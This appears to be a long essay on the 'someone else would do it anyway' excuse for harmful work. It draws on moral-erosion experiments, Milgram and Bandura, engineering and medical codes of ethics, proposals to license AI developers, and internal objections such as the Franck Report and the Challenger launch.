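Falk and colleagues tested how far the argument changes what people do. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 to agree to the killing of a healthy laboratory mouse. The participants first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. If they turned down the money, the mouse would live for about two more years in good conditions. (The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed, so the experiment saved many of them. The participants learned this only afterwards.)

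Of these people, 124 were pivotal, meaning that each alone decided whether one mouse died. The other 128 chose simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake. Each member could take €10 or refuse it, but if even one took the money, all eight mice died. Among people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money. In the groups, 58.6% did, and all the groups' mice died.

A member's refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance of that. If she cares only about consequences, she will take the money unless the death of eight mice matters to her more than ten times as much as €10 does. Taking it also makes the other members' choices less likely to matter, so the more people expect others to take the money, the more of them take it. From the participants' choices and beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9% would have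 killed eight mice for €10 if they had been deciding alone. This figure depends on their model, but it suggests that the groups did something most of their members would have rejected individually.

People's beliefs about the others in their group made a large difference to what they did. In an earlier version of the paper, Falk and Szech (2017) reported that 17 members guessed that nobody else in their group would take the money, and only one of the 17 took it. In a second experiment, uninvolved observers paid for accuracy made similar guesses, which suggests that members hadn't simply adjusted their stated beliefs to excuse what they had just done. About 18% of the people who were certain that refusing would achieve nothing refused anyway.

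In the second experiment, participants chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups where one selfish choice cancelled the whole donation, 58.3% kept it when members chose simultaneously, and 72.1% did when they chose in turn and could see earlier choices. Once one member had kept the money, almost everyone who chose later kept it too, which was reasonable because the donation was already lost. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the selfish share barely changed among those deciding alone, but it rose by 12.5 percentage points in groups that chose simultaneously and 14.2 in groups that chose in turn.

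Workers and firms compete in markets, so economists have also tested whether markets make people more willing to cause harm. In a study by Falk and Szech, 45.9% of participants would kill a mouse for €10 when deciding alone, but 75.9% would do so in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir repeated the study with extra controls and found that the difference arose because people in the market had faced the decision many times and the others only once.

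In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Journal of the European Economic Association, 2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman allowed for this by repeating the individual decisions as often as the market ones. In their markets, every trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF for measles vaccines. When each trader could trade only once per round, a trader who held back reduced the total number of trades, and 16% tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing and cost the charity a lot. When each could make three trades and the market was three times as large, 32% did. When any one trader could supply the whole market, so that others would immediately take up any trade she turned down, 83% tried to make such trades.

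The collapse was just as bad when Ziegler and colleagues put together people with similar, middling scruples, so a takeover by the least scrupulous traders doesn't seem to explain it. Traders also became more active when the researchers led them to expect that more of the others would be active. Both results suggest that people acted mainly because of the replacement argument.

Researchers disagree about whether a moral norm stops people from using the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), a working paper, reported that people did not use this excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly where no norm existed. The published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023), was more cautious, saying that the data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. In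 contrast, participants in a study by Ziegler and colleagues thought trading was about equally inappropriate in all the markets, but most still traded when they were replaceable.

These findings may be compatible if people hold back partly because they expect others to hold back too. Everyone in a profession can disapprove of a kind of work but expect colleagues to accept it, and then each of them has the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. A norm of refusing the work removes that excuse as long as people believe their colleagues will follow it.

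Just hearing the excuse may also weaken someone's resolve. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) surveyed 2,414 Germans who had to choose between cheaper products and ones with lower carbon emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Some also read that if they didn't take the flight, someone else might. In the preliminary results, this made selfish choices more common, especially for travel and clothing. Reading that the seat might otherwise stay empty had a stronger effect. Parnas heard a similar argument from colleagues, who said that the government would spend the money anyway, so they might as well use it well.

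These experiments show that the replacement argument changes what people do, including people who think the act is wrong. They don't show how many engineers would accept a harmful project, because the participants were anonymous, the sums were small and nobody's career was at risk. The experimenters also made replacement instant and free, whereas replacing a specialist usually takes time or money.

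### Bandura and Milgram

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people normally avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, and he listed eight ways they turn off that self-condemnation. They may give the act a worthy purpose, call it by a mild name or compare it with something worse, as Haber did when he said that gas was no crueller than flying metal. They may pass responsibility up to a superior, like the Volkswagen engineers who asked a manager and carried on, or spread it across a group. They may ignore or play down the results. They may blame the victims or treat them as less than human, as when staff at Unit 731 called their prisoners "logs".

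In an experiment that Bandura and two colleagues published in 1975, students gave other people what they believed were electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks when a group shared responsibility for the level. They also chose stronger shocks for people they had overheard an assistant describe in degrading terms.

Bandura's list describes what a reason does for the person who gives it, whether or not the reason is true. A physicist who joined the atomic bomb project in 1942 to stop Hitler from getting a monopoly was giving his work a worthy purpose, and he was probably right that it had one. An engineer who notices one of these mechanisms in her own thinking has grounds to check the reason, but she may find that it is sound.

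Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the best-known evidence on passing responsibility to people in authority. Each participant believed he was helping with a study of learning by giving a man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, for wrong answers. The man was an actor and received no shocks. When he protested and the participant hesitated, an experimenter told the participant to go on. In the standard version, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

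Two of Milgram's variations are closer to working life. In one, the participant sat with two other "teachers", who were actors. One actor refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 4 of 40 participants then went on to the maximum shock. The participants had seen that they could stop and that nothing terrible happened to people who did. In the other variation, an actor gave the shocks while the participant did a minor task, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Most specialists on a large project are in a similar position, since someone else carries out the act that does the harm.

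Later researchers have found serious problems with Milgram's work. Gina Perry found in his archive that the experimenter often departed from the script and pressed people much harder than the published reports suggest. Many participants also suspected that the shocks were fake. In 2020 Perry and colleagues analysed unpublished data and found that people who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that participants who continued did so more because they identified with the scientist and thought his research was valuable than out of blind obedience. If that is right, these participants were more like Parnas's colleagues than like soldiers following orders.

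The finding about peers is also less certain than it looks. In 2009 Jerry Burger published a partial replication that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. About 70% of participants were willing to continue past that point, compared with 63% of those who had first watched another person refuse, a difference that could be due to chance. Burger used one refuser, who stopped early, and Milgram used two, so the studies do not contradict each other. But an engineer who is the only one refusing probably cannot count on colleagues to follow her example.

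### The case for doing the work

Refusing the work can be the wrong choice, and the strongest reason is that countries need to defend themselves. Parnas said he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country, but he admired democracies such as Switzerland, whose armed forces threaten nobody except invaders. He agreed with Einstein that in some circumstances people who refuse to work on weapons may leave the world to its worst enemies. Weapons take years to develop, so a country needs willing engineers well before it is invaded. An engineer who refuses all such work also still enjoys the protection her colleagues provide.

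Parnas's argument about litter can also support doing the work. If every scrupulous engineer in the democracies refused to build weapons, governments that punish refusal would still have them. A pacifist can reply that engineers on every side believe this, and that their belief keeps arms races going. The false alarm that kept Alibek at work is a good example. But this reply shows only that engineers should check whether a threat is real, not that every threat is imaginary. Parnas judged weapons work by asking whether the weapon was precise enough to spare civilians and whether the country that owned it was likely to misuse it. By 1987 he had decided that the United States was likely to misuse its weapons, and he wanted no more contracts with its military. Many equally careful engineers would have judged the United States differently.

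Specialists also have good reason to defer to an elected government on questions that are only partly technical, as long as it acts lawfully and the public can find out what it is doing. Neither condition held for the Nazi killing of patients or for Biopreparat. Whether a country should have a missile shield is one of these questions, because it also depends on risk, money and relations with other states. If a programmer could block a policy because she disliked it, she would have more power than any voter. Parnas's resignation was compatible with deferring to the government, because he thought voters had a false idea of what software could do, and he told them so.

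An engineer's refusal to work on a weapon cannot both change nothing, because someone else will do the job, and override an elected government, though a manager might tell her both. If she is easy to replace, the government will get its weapon without her. The democratic objection is much stronger when a few people have skills nobody else has, or when a whole profession refuses together.

While thousands of researchers were pledging to refuse SDI money, some scientists who doubted the programme also objected to pressure on colleagues who accepted it. Jack Ruina, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about using research funding to send political messages, because informal peer pressure damages the intellectual climate. Philip Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens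 More Than Academic Freedom* that the funding itself resulted from political pressure. Both were right about the pressure they described. Ruina's point is a good reason to argue with a colleague openly and not to let her politics affect how one reviews her research.

The hope of influence from within is harder to assess, because it gives a person a reason to stay however badly things go. In a 1968 article, *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia in the US government during the Vietnam War, described how officials with doubts kept quiet on one issue to keep their influence on the next, and then did the same again. He called this the "effectiveness trap". An engineer can avoid it by deciding what she wants to change and how long she will try. Alex Turner's two-month campaign inside Google DeepMind roughly followed this approach.

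## Codes of ethics and professional licences

A profession could try to weaken the replacement argument by adding a rule to its code of ethics that members refuse certain work. Most engineering codes have no such rule. Members are expected to protect the public, but each member decides whether a particular project would harm it.

Even a general code can help an engineer with doubts. She may learn from it that her profession expects her to report a danger outside the firm if her managers ignore it. She can also cite it to her manager as a professional standard that the work breaches, which is harder to dismiss than a personal dislike. If the code is backed by a licence, an engineer who breaches it also risks losing the right to practise.

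### What the engineering codes require

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society for computing professionals, adopted its current code in 2018. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) last made major changes to its code in 2020. The table compares both codes with that of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States.

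| | ACM | IEEE | NSPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The public | The public good is the "paramount consideration" | Hold public safety, health and welfare paramount | The same, while also serving the employer faithfully |
| A danger that managers ignore | It "may be necessary" to blow the whistle, after careful assessment | Promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public | If overruled when life or property is at risk, notify the employer and any other appropriate authority |
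| Confidential information | Keep it secret unless it is evidence of a breach of the law, the organisation's rules or the code, and then tell only the appropriate authorities | No specific clause | Keep it secret unless the law or the code allows disclosure |
| Breaches by others | Consider reporting them to the ACM | Do not retaliate against anyone who reports one | Report them to professional bodies and, where relevant, public authorities |
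| Worst penalty | Loss of membership | Loss of membership | Loss of membership, though state boards can withdraw a licence under similar rules |

The ACM code gives the most support to someone who wants to refuse a task. It makes a professional's own ethical judgement the "final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment. Its clause on machine learning adds that if a system's future risks cannot be reliably predicted, they must be reassessed frequently while the system is in use, or it "should not be deployed". A Google engineer could fairly cite this clause against putting Gemini on a network where she cannot see how it behaves. Her managers could answer that the customer will reassess the risks, since the clause does not specify who must.

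None of the three codes forbids work on weapons or surveillance. The ACM code even allows for systems that harm people on purpose, as long as those responsible make sure the harm is "ethically justified". An engineer who builds missiles to defend her country and a colleague who refuses to build them can therefore both claim to follow it. This vagueness is reasonable in a society whose members disagree about war, but it means the code cannot settle the disputes that divide them most.

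### Whether a code changes what developers decide

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code's effect on decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

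All the participants then considered 11 scenarios, most of them adapted from questions developers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. For each scenario, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario between those who had seen the code and those who had not, among either the students or the professionals. In a scenario resembling the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

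The researchers analysed each scenario separately, with only about 50 professionals in each group, so they would probably have missed a modest effect, such as a code changing one answer in ten. The comparison group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code works better than a general appeal to ethics. It seems that it doesn't, or at least not by much.

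A questionnaire also can't test most of the ways a code might help. The participants had no manager to argue with and no colleagues to persuade, so they had no occasion to cite the code, and nobody could punish them for breaching it. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that they measured intentions, not behaviour. Their result is fair evidence that reading a code once does little to change a developer's mind, but almost no evidence about whether a code helps someone who has already decided that a project is wrong.

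The researchers also asked participants whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known scandals might influence developers more than principles do. That is plausible, but students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways. The 19 may also have known that a Volkswagen engineer had gone to prison, and if so they were responding to a penalty.

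In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined more than 30 years of studies of unethical choices at work. Once they allowed for other features of the organisation, having a code of conduct made no detectable difference. But employees who thought their organisation enforced its code made fewer unethical choices. Much of this evidence is correlational, so part of the difference may arise because well-run firms both enforce their codes and hire more scrupulous people.

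Those studies mostly concern employers' own codes, which help least when the employer has ordered the harmful work. A company that strictly enforces its rules on expenses and confidentiality may simply make an engineer more obedient. Tech Monitor reported on a survey of IT staff by BCS, the British professional body for computing, in which 13% of respondents said their employer had threatened them with discipline or dismissal if they reported ethical concerns about AI.

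Later work on developers gives little reason to expect more from codes alone. In *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2021), Jan Gogoll and colleagues argued that codes list values without showing how to weigh them against each other, so developers can pick whichever ones suit a decision they have already made. Their argument is philosophical, not experimental, but it fits an engineer who cites the public good both for and against a missile.

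### Anaesthetists and a California execution

The American Medical Association's code has a much more specific rule that forbids doctors to take part in executions, even by monitoring a prisoner's vital signs.

In February 2006 California was preparing to execute Michael Morales with three drugs. His lawyers argued that the second drug would paralyse him, so nobody would notice his agony if the first, an anaesthetic, failed. Judge Jeremy Fogel told the state either to use only anaesthetic or to have a qualified person make sure that Morales was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed to attend, but shortly before the execution they learned that an appeal court expected them to intervene if Morales woke up or seemed to be in pain. They withdrew because they considered any such intervention medically unethical.

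The state then proposed to kill him with anaesthetic alone. Fogel required a licensed medical professional to inject it, but the prison could not find one in time, so officials called off the execution. In December Fogel ruled that California's lethal injection procedure was unconstitutional. The state has not executed anyone since, mostly because of later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium in 2019.

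The execution that night depended on the two anaesthetists because a court had made their presence a condition. They had agreed to attend despite the code's ban, and refused only when they learned exactly what they might have to do.

Elsewhere, states have usually found doctors to take part in executions. In 2007 North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline any doctor who did so, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board could not, because state law required a doctor to be present. That year the law professor Ty Alper reported that doctors regularly participated in executions and that no medical board had ever disciplined one for it. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies specialists, warned that anaesthetists who took part could lose their certification.

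Some doctors who take part in executions do so for moral reasons. Carlo Musso, who attended executions in Georgia, told the surgeon Atul Gawande in 2006 that he regarded them as an end-of-life issue. If the execution will happen anyway, a doctor may be able to spare the prisoner pain. Supporters of the ban argue that patients need to know that doctors never use their skills to kill for the state, and that a doctor's presence makes an execution look like medical care. A profession can enforce such a rule only as far as the law allows. This limit also protects voters, because without it a medical board could in effect abolish a punishment that elected legislators had chosen to keep.

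### Psychologists at Guantánamo

During the US "war on terror", the Pentagon used health professionals to advise interrogators at the Guantánamo Bay detention camp. In 2006 the professional associations of American doctors and psychiatrists told their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The American Psychological Association still allowed psychologists to take part, and the Pentagon said it would try to use them instead. On the scale for judging refusals, the psychiatrists' ban counts as moving the work to another supplier, here a neighbouring profession.

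Psychologists who opposed this work won a vote of the association's members in 2008, but the association did not treat the result as an enforceable part of its ethics code. In July 2015 an independent investigation by the lawyer David Hoffman found that association officials had colluded with Defense Department officials to keep the association's rules from restricting the military. The next month the association's council voted 157 to 1 to ban psychologists from national-security interrogations. The new policy also barred them from working with detainees at sites such as Guantánamo unless they worked directly for the detainees or for an independent human-rights body.

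The *New York Times* reported that by the end of 2015 the general responsible for Guantánamo had withdrawn psychologists from a wide range of work with detainees, citing the new policy. Military psychologists need a state licence, and many state boards draw on the association's ethics code, so commanders had reason to fear that psychologists who ignored the ban would risk their careers.

But the ban came long after the worst abuses. President Obama had ended the CIA's brutal interrogation programme in 2009. James Mitchell, one of the two psychologists who designed it, had left the association in 2006, so it could not discipline him, and the Texas licensing board dismissed a complaint against him. The ban also had the drawback that military psychologists could no longer treat detainees. Supporters replied that prisoners could hardly trust a therapist who worked for their jailers, and in 2018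 the council rejected a proposal to let military psychologists treat them again.

### The case against Wouter Basson

Wouter Basson, a South African army doctor and cardiologist, led Project Coast, the apartheid government's chemical and biological weapons programme. It closed in 1995, and in 2002 a judge acquitted him of murder, fraud and drug offences. The Health Professions Council of South Africa, which licenses doctors, began its own hearing in 2007. *Twenty years an accused* (2020), a law journal article on the proceedings, sets out the four charges on which the council's panel found him guilty of unprofessional conduct in December 2013:

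- coordinating the production of drugs and tear gas on a large scale
- having mortar shells filled with tear gas, some of them for use in Angola
- supplying drugs to sedate people whom soldiers were kidnapping across the border
- providing cyanide capsules so that members of special units could kill themselves

Basson answered that he had acted as a soldier and not as a doctor, that the victims were not his patients, and that he had not known about the relevant conventions. The panel rejected all of this and decided that military orders did not release him from his duties as a doctor, according to Daily Maverick's *Dr Delay* (2026). This principle is important for anyone with a licence, because it means that an employer can't remove a doctor's professional duties by giving her a different job title.

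The council has still not managed to punish him. When the panel met to sentence him in January 2015, two of its members turned out to have links to medical associations that were calling for his removal from the register. In 2019 the High Court ruled that both should have stood down, and the council failed to get an appeal heard. MedicalBrief quoted the court as calling this first case a "comedy of errors" and put its cost at 20 million rand.

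The council appointed a new panel in March 2023. Basson was due to plead on 11 April 2025, but two days earlier he asked the High Court to stop the case permanently (Daniels, 2025, *Wouter Basson turns to court to halt HPCSA disciplinary proceedings*). He argued that the events were 40 to 45 years old and that he needed to move on with his life. The court refused, finding too little evidence that continuing would harm him (Venter, *Gauteng High Court denies Dr Basson's request to halt disciplinary proceedings*). In April 2026 Basson, aged 75 and with a thriving private practice in Cape Town, faced the same four charges again.

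Under apartheid, the regulator's predecessor had also been reluctant to act against doctors. After the activist Steve Biko died of head injuries in police custody in 1977, it declined to discipline the two doctors who had examined him. Other doctors sued, and in 1985 a court ordered an inquiry, after which the predecessor body struck one of the two off the register. The threat of losing his licence had no visible effect on Basson's work on Project Coast, because in the 1980s he had little reason to expect that a South African medical body would punish a senior officer for carrying out government policy.

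Some of the later delay came from rules that also protect objectors. If a regulator could use a panel of a doctor's declared opponents to strike her off, it could do the same to a doctor who had embarrassed the government. But a fair panel in 2013 could have avoided most of the delay.

### The engineers at BART

In 1972 a new railway, BART, was being built around San Francisco, and its trains would run under automatic control. Three engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder, thought the contractor was not testing the control system properly. Their managers took no effective action, so they went privately to a member of BART's board, who made their concerns public. The board backed the managers, who dismissed all three engineers in March.

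BART opened in September. Three weeks later a faulty electronic component made a train speed up as it approached Fremont station and run off the end of the track, injuring several people. The engineers had not predicted that fault, but the accident supported their general complaint about testing. State officials investigated. The project continued, but for years BART had to keep its trains further apart than planned, probably more because of the crash than the engineers' warnings.

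The three men sued BART. In January 1975 the IEEE filed a brief supporting the principle at stake, the first time it had done so in such a case. It argued that every engineer's contract includes an unwritten promise by the employer not to dismiss him for protecting the public as his profession's ethics require. If the court had agreed, engineers could have used their code to enforce a legal right against their employers.

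No judge ruled on the argument, because the engineers settled before trial, reportedly for $75,000 between them. They had weakened their case by at first denying to their managers that they were the board member's source. The code had given them a good reason to speak up but didn't protect them when they did, and the brief came almost three years after they lost their jobs.

Five years later a court in another state accepted part of the idea. Grace Pierce, a doctor at a drug company in New Jersey, had objected to testing a medicine that contained a large amount of saccharin, which some scientists then suspected of causing cancer. She resigned after the company demoted her, and sued. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear mandate of public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes be the source of one. Pierce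 still lost, because the court thought that the Hippocratic oath was too general to forbid the research and that she was relying on her own judgement in a matter on which doctors could disagree. A code has to forbid something fairly specific to protect an employee in court, so a vague one like the ACM's would probably fail for the same reason.

### Why software has no general licence

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, and its licensing board asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help with an exam. The ACM's council voted against licensing in May 1999. In June 2000 the ACM withdrew from the committee it ran with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing.

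The ACM explained its reasons in its magazine, *Communications of the ACM*. Under American law, a software engineer could get a licence only by becoming a Professional Engineer, which required passing exams that covered subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. A licence would also be an official assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and the council did not think anyone knew enough to give that assurance. *Not Now, Not Like This*, an article in the same magazine, said that architects and engineers could check a building's design against building codes, but that no such codes existed for programs.

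According to the same article, the Texas scheme covered consultants but not employees of companies that made safety-critical systems. Many American states have a similar exemption for engineers employed in industry. Excluding these employees was the Texas scheme's most serious defect for engineers under pressure from an employer, because they would have needed its protection.

Supporters of licensing thought waiting for perfect standards was a mistake. Some members of the ACM's advisory panel hoped licensing would help the field mature, and others wanted to improve schemes they considered inevitable. David Parnas, who had resigned from the missile-defence panel in 1985, also favoured licensing software engineers. Opponents thought a bad licence could do damage. Cem Kaner, in *Software Engineering's "Body of Knowledge"*, called licensing premature and likely to seriously harm the profession.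 Kaner, a professor of software engineering and a lawyer with an interest in malpractice, had served on one of the ACM's study panels.

Licensing software engineers in Texas did not have the effects that people had hoped for or feared. After four years of it, academics at Rice University in Houston wrote in Communications of the ACM that no student had asked them about licensing, which was "basically invisible within the software industry".

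The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) introduced a national licensing exam in software engineering in 2013. It drew 81 candidates over five sittings, and the council ended it after April 2019. Aaron Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, blamed the low numbers on the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, because many competent programmers lacked the background for it. He still wanted software engineers to get licences, through a related exam in computer engineering, because software may be the most complex safety component of a modern system.

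Collins's explanation is probably right, but programmers also had little reason to take the exam. Employers didn't ask for the licence, and almost anyone could legally write software without it. A voluntary licence gives an engineer very little power to refuse work, because her employer can give it to an unlicensed colleague.

### Proposals to license AI developers

In *Setting a Higher Bar*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2023) makes the most detailed case for licensing the people who build AI. She proposes that legislators make it illegal to build AI without a licence. A body of AI engineers would set the entry requirements, write binding standards and decide which jobs count as building AI. It could suspend or expel anyone who broke the rules, and people harmed by careless work could sue the engineers for malpractice.

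Sharma thinks this would benefit engineers as well as the public. An engineer ordered to skip a safety check could reply that she would lose her licence and that the company might be liable too. Sharma responds to the objection that nobody yet knows what safe AI development requires by arguing that medicine also began with crude rules against the worst practices and improved them over time. That is a good answer to the ACM's old demand for a test that could guarantee safety, since no medical exam guarantees a good doctor either. It is less clear that a licensing body could keep its rules up to date, or agree on who needs a licence when a model depends on researchers, data workers and programmers in several countries.

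Her plan would help most with careless work. It would have done little for the Google staff who objected to the Pentagon agreement, because selling a sound model to a lawful customer is not malpractice. They would have needed a specific ban like the one on doctors taking part in executions, and AI developers are far from agreeing on one. A legislature could also overrule such a ban, as it can for doctors. A government that wanted a weapon badly enough could change the licence's conditions, much as the Nazi state redefined German doctors' duties.

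Professional bodies have also proposed licensing people who work on AI. NSPE wants those who design, develop or oversee AI that directly affects public safety to meet the same licensing standards as professional engineers. In 2024 the president of BCS, Alastair Revell, asked the British government to make its chartered status a licence to practise in fields such as AI, UKAuthority reported in *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off*. He admitted that BCS could expel a member but could not stop that person from working.

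In a YouGov survey for BCS in the summer of 2025, 82% of British adults thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should have to register and meet independent standards. BCS then recommended compulsory registration for all technology jobs in the public sector, including contractors. BCS would gain members and influence from such rules, and respondents who favoured registration may not have considered what it would cost or whom it would exclude.

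Governments have so far focused more on the people who check AI systems than on those who build them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance, the independent evaluation of AI systems. Certification or registration might follow. In the United States, members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill in June 2026 that would license independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026).

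The Trump administration's framework for the most advanced AI models, reportedly finalised in August 2026, is officially voluntary. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argued that companies have no real choice about following it. If so, the government can now withhold approval from a model, but an employer can still dismiss engineers who refuse to work on it.

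## Objecting inside the organisation

Most engineering codes expect a member who sees a danger to tell her employer first. This is a sensible first step, because she usually loses less by objecting than by resigning, and her managers may not know what she knows. But the manager she tells often isn't the person who decides, and an objection can stall on its way up without anyone rejecting it. The evidence from four disputes, two of them from 2026, is enough to trace the objection upwards and see where it stopped.

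### Chicago, 1945

By the spring of 1945 the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago had done most of its work on the atomic bomb, and its scientists had time to think about how the government would use it. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to someone senior in government before the United States used a bomb. In June he chaired the committee of seven scientists that wrote the Franck Report.

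The committee based its case mostly on what would happen after the war. It expected the American monopoly to last only a few years, because other countries knew the basic physics and could find uranium, and it warned that crowded American cities would make easy targets. It argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that other governments would hardly trust a country that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. If Japan still refused to surrender, the United States might then use the bomb with international support.

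Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June with Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago project. They could not see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, so they left the report with his staff. Compton attached a note objecting that the committee had not mentioned the lives the bomb might save.

Franck's proposal also came late. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson, had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Its scientific panel of Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence then considered the alternatives. Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes the panel's conclusion: "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." There were serious arguments for this. A demonstration might fail, it would use up one of very few bombs, and Japan's military leaders might ignore it. The panel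 admitted that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions, but the Interim Committee kept to its recommendation. Franck's proposal reached people close to the decision, and they turned it down.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had helped start the American bomb project in 1939 by writing the letter that Einstein signed. In the spring of 1945 he gave a memorandum to James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, who refused to pass it to President Truman. Szilard then wrote a petition to the president. In his first draft he opposed any use of the bomb on moral grounds. In the final version, dated 17 July, he wrote that atomic attacks could not be justified unless the United States had published its peace terms in detail and given Japan a chance to surrender. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed it.

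Few people elsewhere had the chance to sign the petition. At Oak Ridge a version spread quickly until the military stopped it, saying it revealed that the project had a usable weapon. The physicist Edward Teller was going to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure. Compartmentalisation further reduced the number of signatories, since most of the project's workers did not know about the bomb.

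On 12 July the Chicago laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists at Compton's request. Only 23 wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The most popular option, with 69 votes, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by a new chance to surrender. Another 39 preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, 16 wanted a public demonstration and no military use, and three wanted to keep the bomb secret and not use it. Most wanted Japan to have some kind of warning, but the top choice was vague enough to cover anything from an explosion over open water to the destruction of a town.

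General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who sent it on 24 July to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, along with the poll results. The next day the army issued the order to drop the bomb. Nichols passed the petition to Groves, who kept it until August before sending it to Stimson's office. An assistant there filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

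Szilard's petition would probably have changed nothing even if Truman had seen it. Truman's advisers had already rejected a demonstration, and on 26 July the Allies published terms for Japan's surrender, which partly met Szilard's demand but did not mention the atomic bomb. Still, deference to elected government does not justify what Groves did, because the scientists were asking the elected president to hear their view before deciding, and an unelected general prevented that. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves later looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard but found none, and few of the signers went on working on weapons. Some could not get security clearances, and others still objected to the work.

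### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers in Utah tried to stop the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Each booster came in sections, and two rubber rings called O-rings sealed each joint against burning gas. Forecasters expected a freezing night at the Florida launch site, and cold rubber is slow to spring back and fill a gap.

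Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, had warned Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, in July 1985 that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The company set up a team to improve the seals, but Boisjoly complained that it got little support. On 27 January he and his colleagues presented their evidence to NASA in a telephone conference. On the coldest launch so far, with the seals at about 12°C, hot gas had leaked past the first ring in two joints and left soot behind it. In laboratory tests, a compressed ring recovered in about two seconds at 24°C but had not recovered after ten minutes at 10°C.

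Lund recommended waiting until the seals were at 12°C or warmer. NASA's managers found the case weak, partly because gas had also leaked during a launch at 24°C. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

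Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again until they saw it was having no effect. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the four managers agreed, without polling the engineers, to recommend a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The next day a joint leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

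The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the officials with final authority over the launch had never heard about the argument. It also heard evidence that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but Lund testified that this time the company had tried to prove they would not work, and could not. Boisjoly could not quantify the risk, but he said he knew the cold was "away from goodness".

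The engineers could have presented the data better. The commission later found damage on all four launches below about 18°C, but on only three of the twenty at higher temperatures. Boisjoly and his co-authors replied to critics in 2002 that the engineers had lacked some of those temperatures. In any case, they should not have needed proof. Waiting for warmer weather would have cost NASA money and caused some embarrassment, while a failed joint could kill the crew, so evidence that the risk was well above normal was enough reason to wait.

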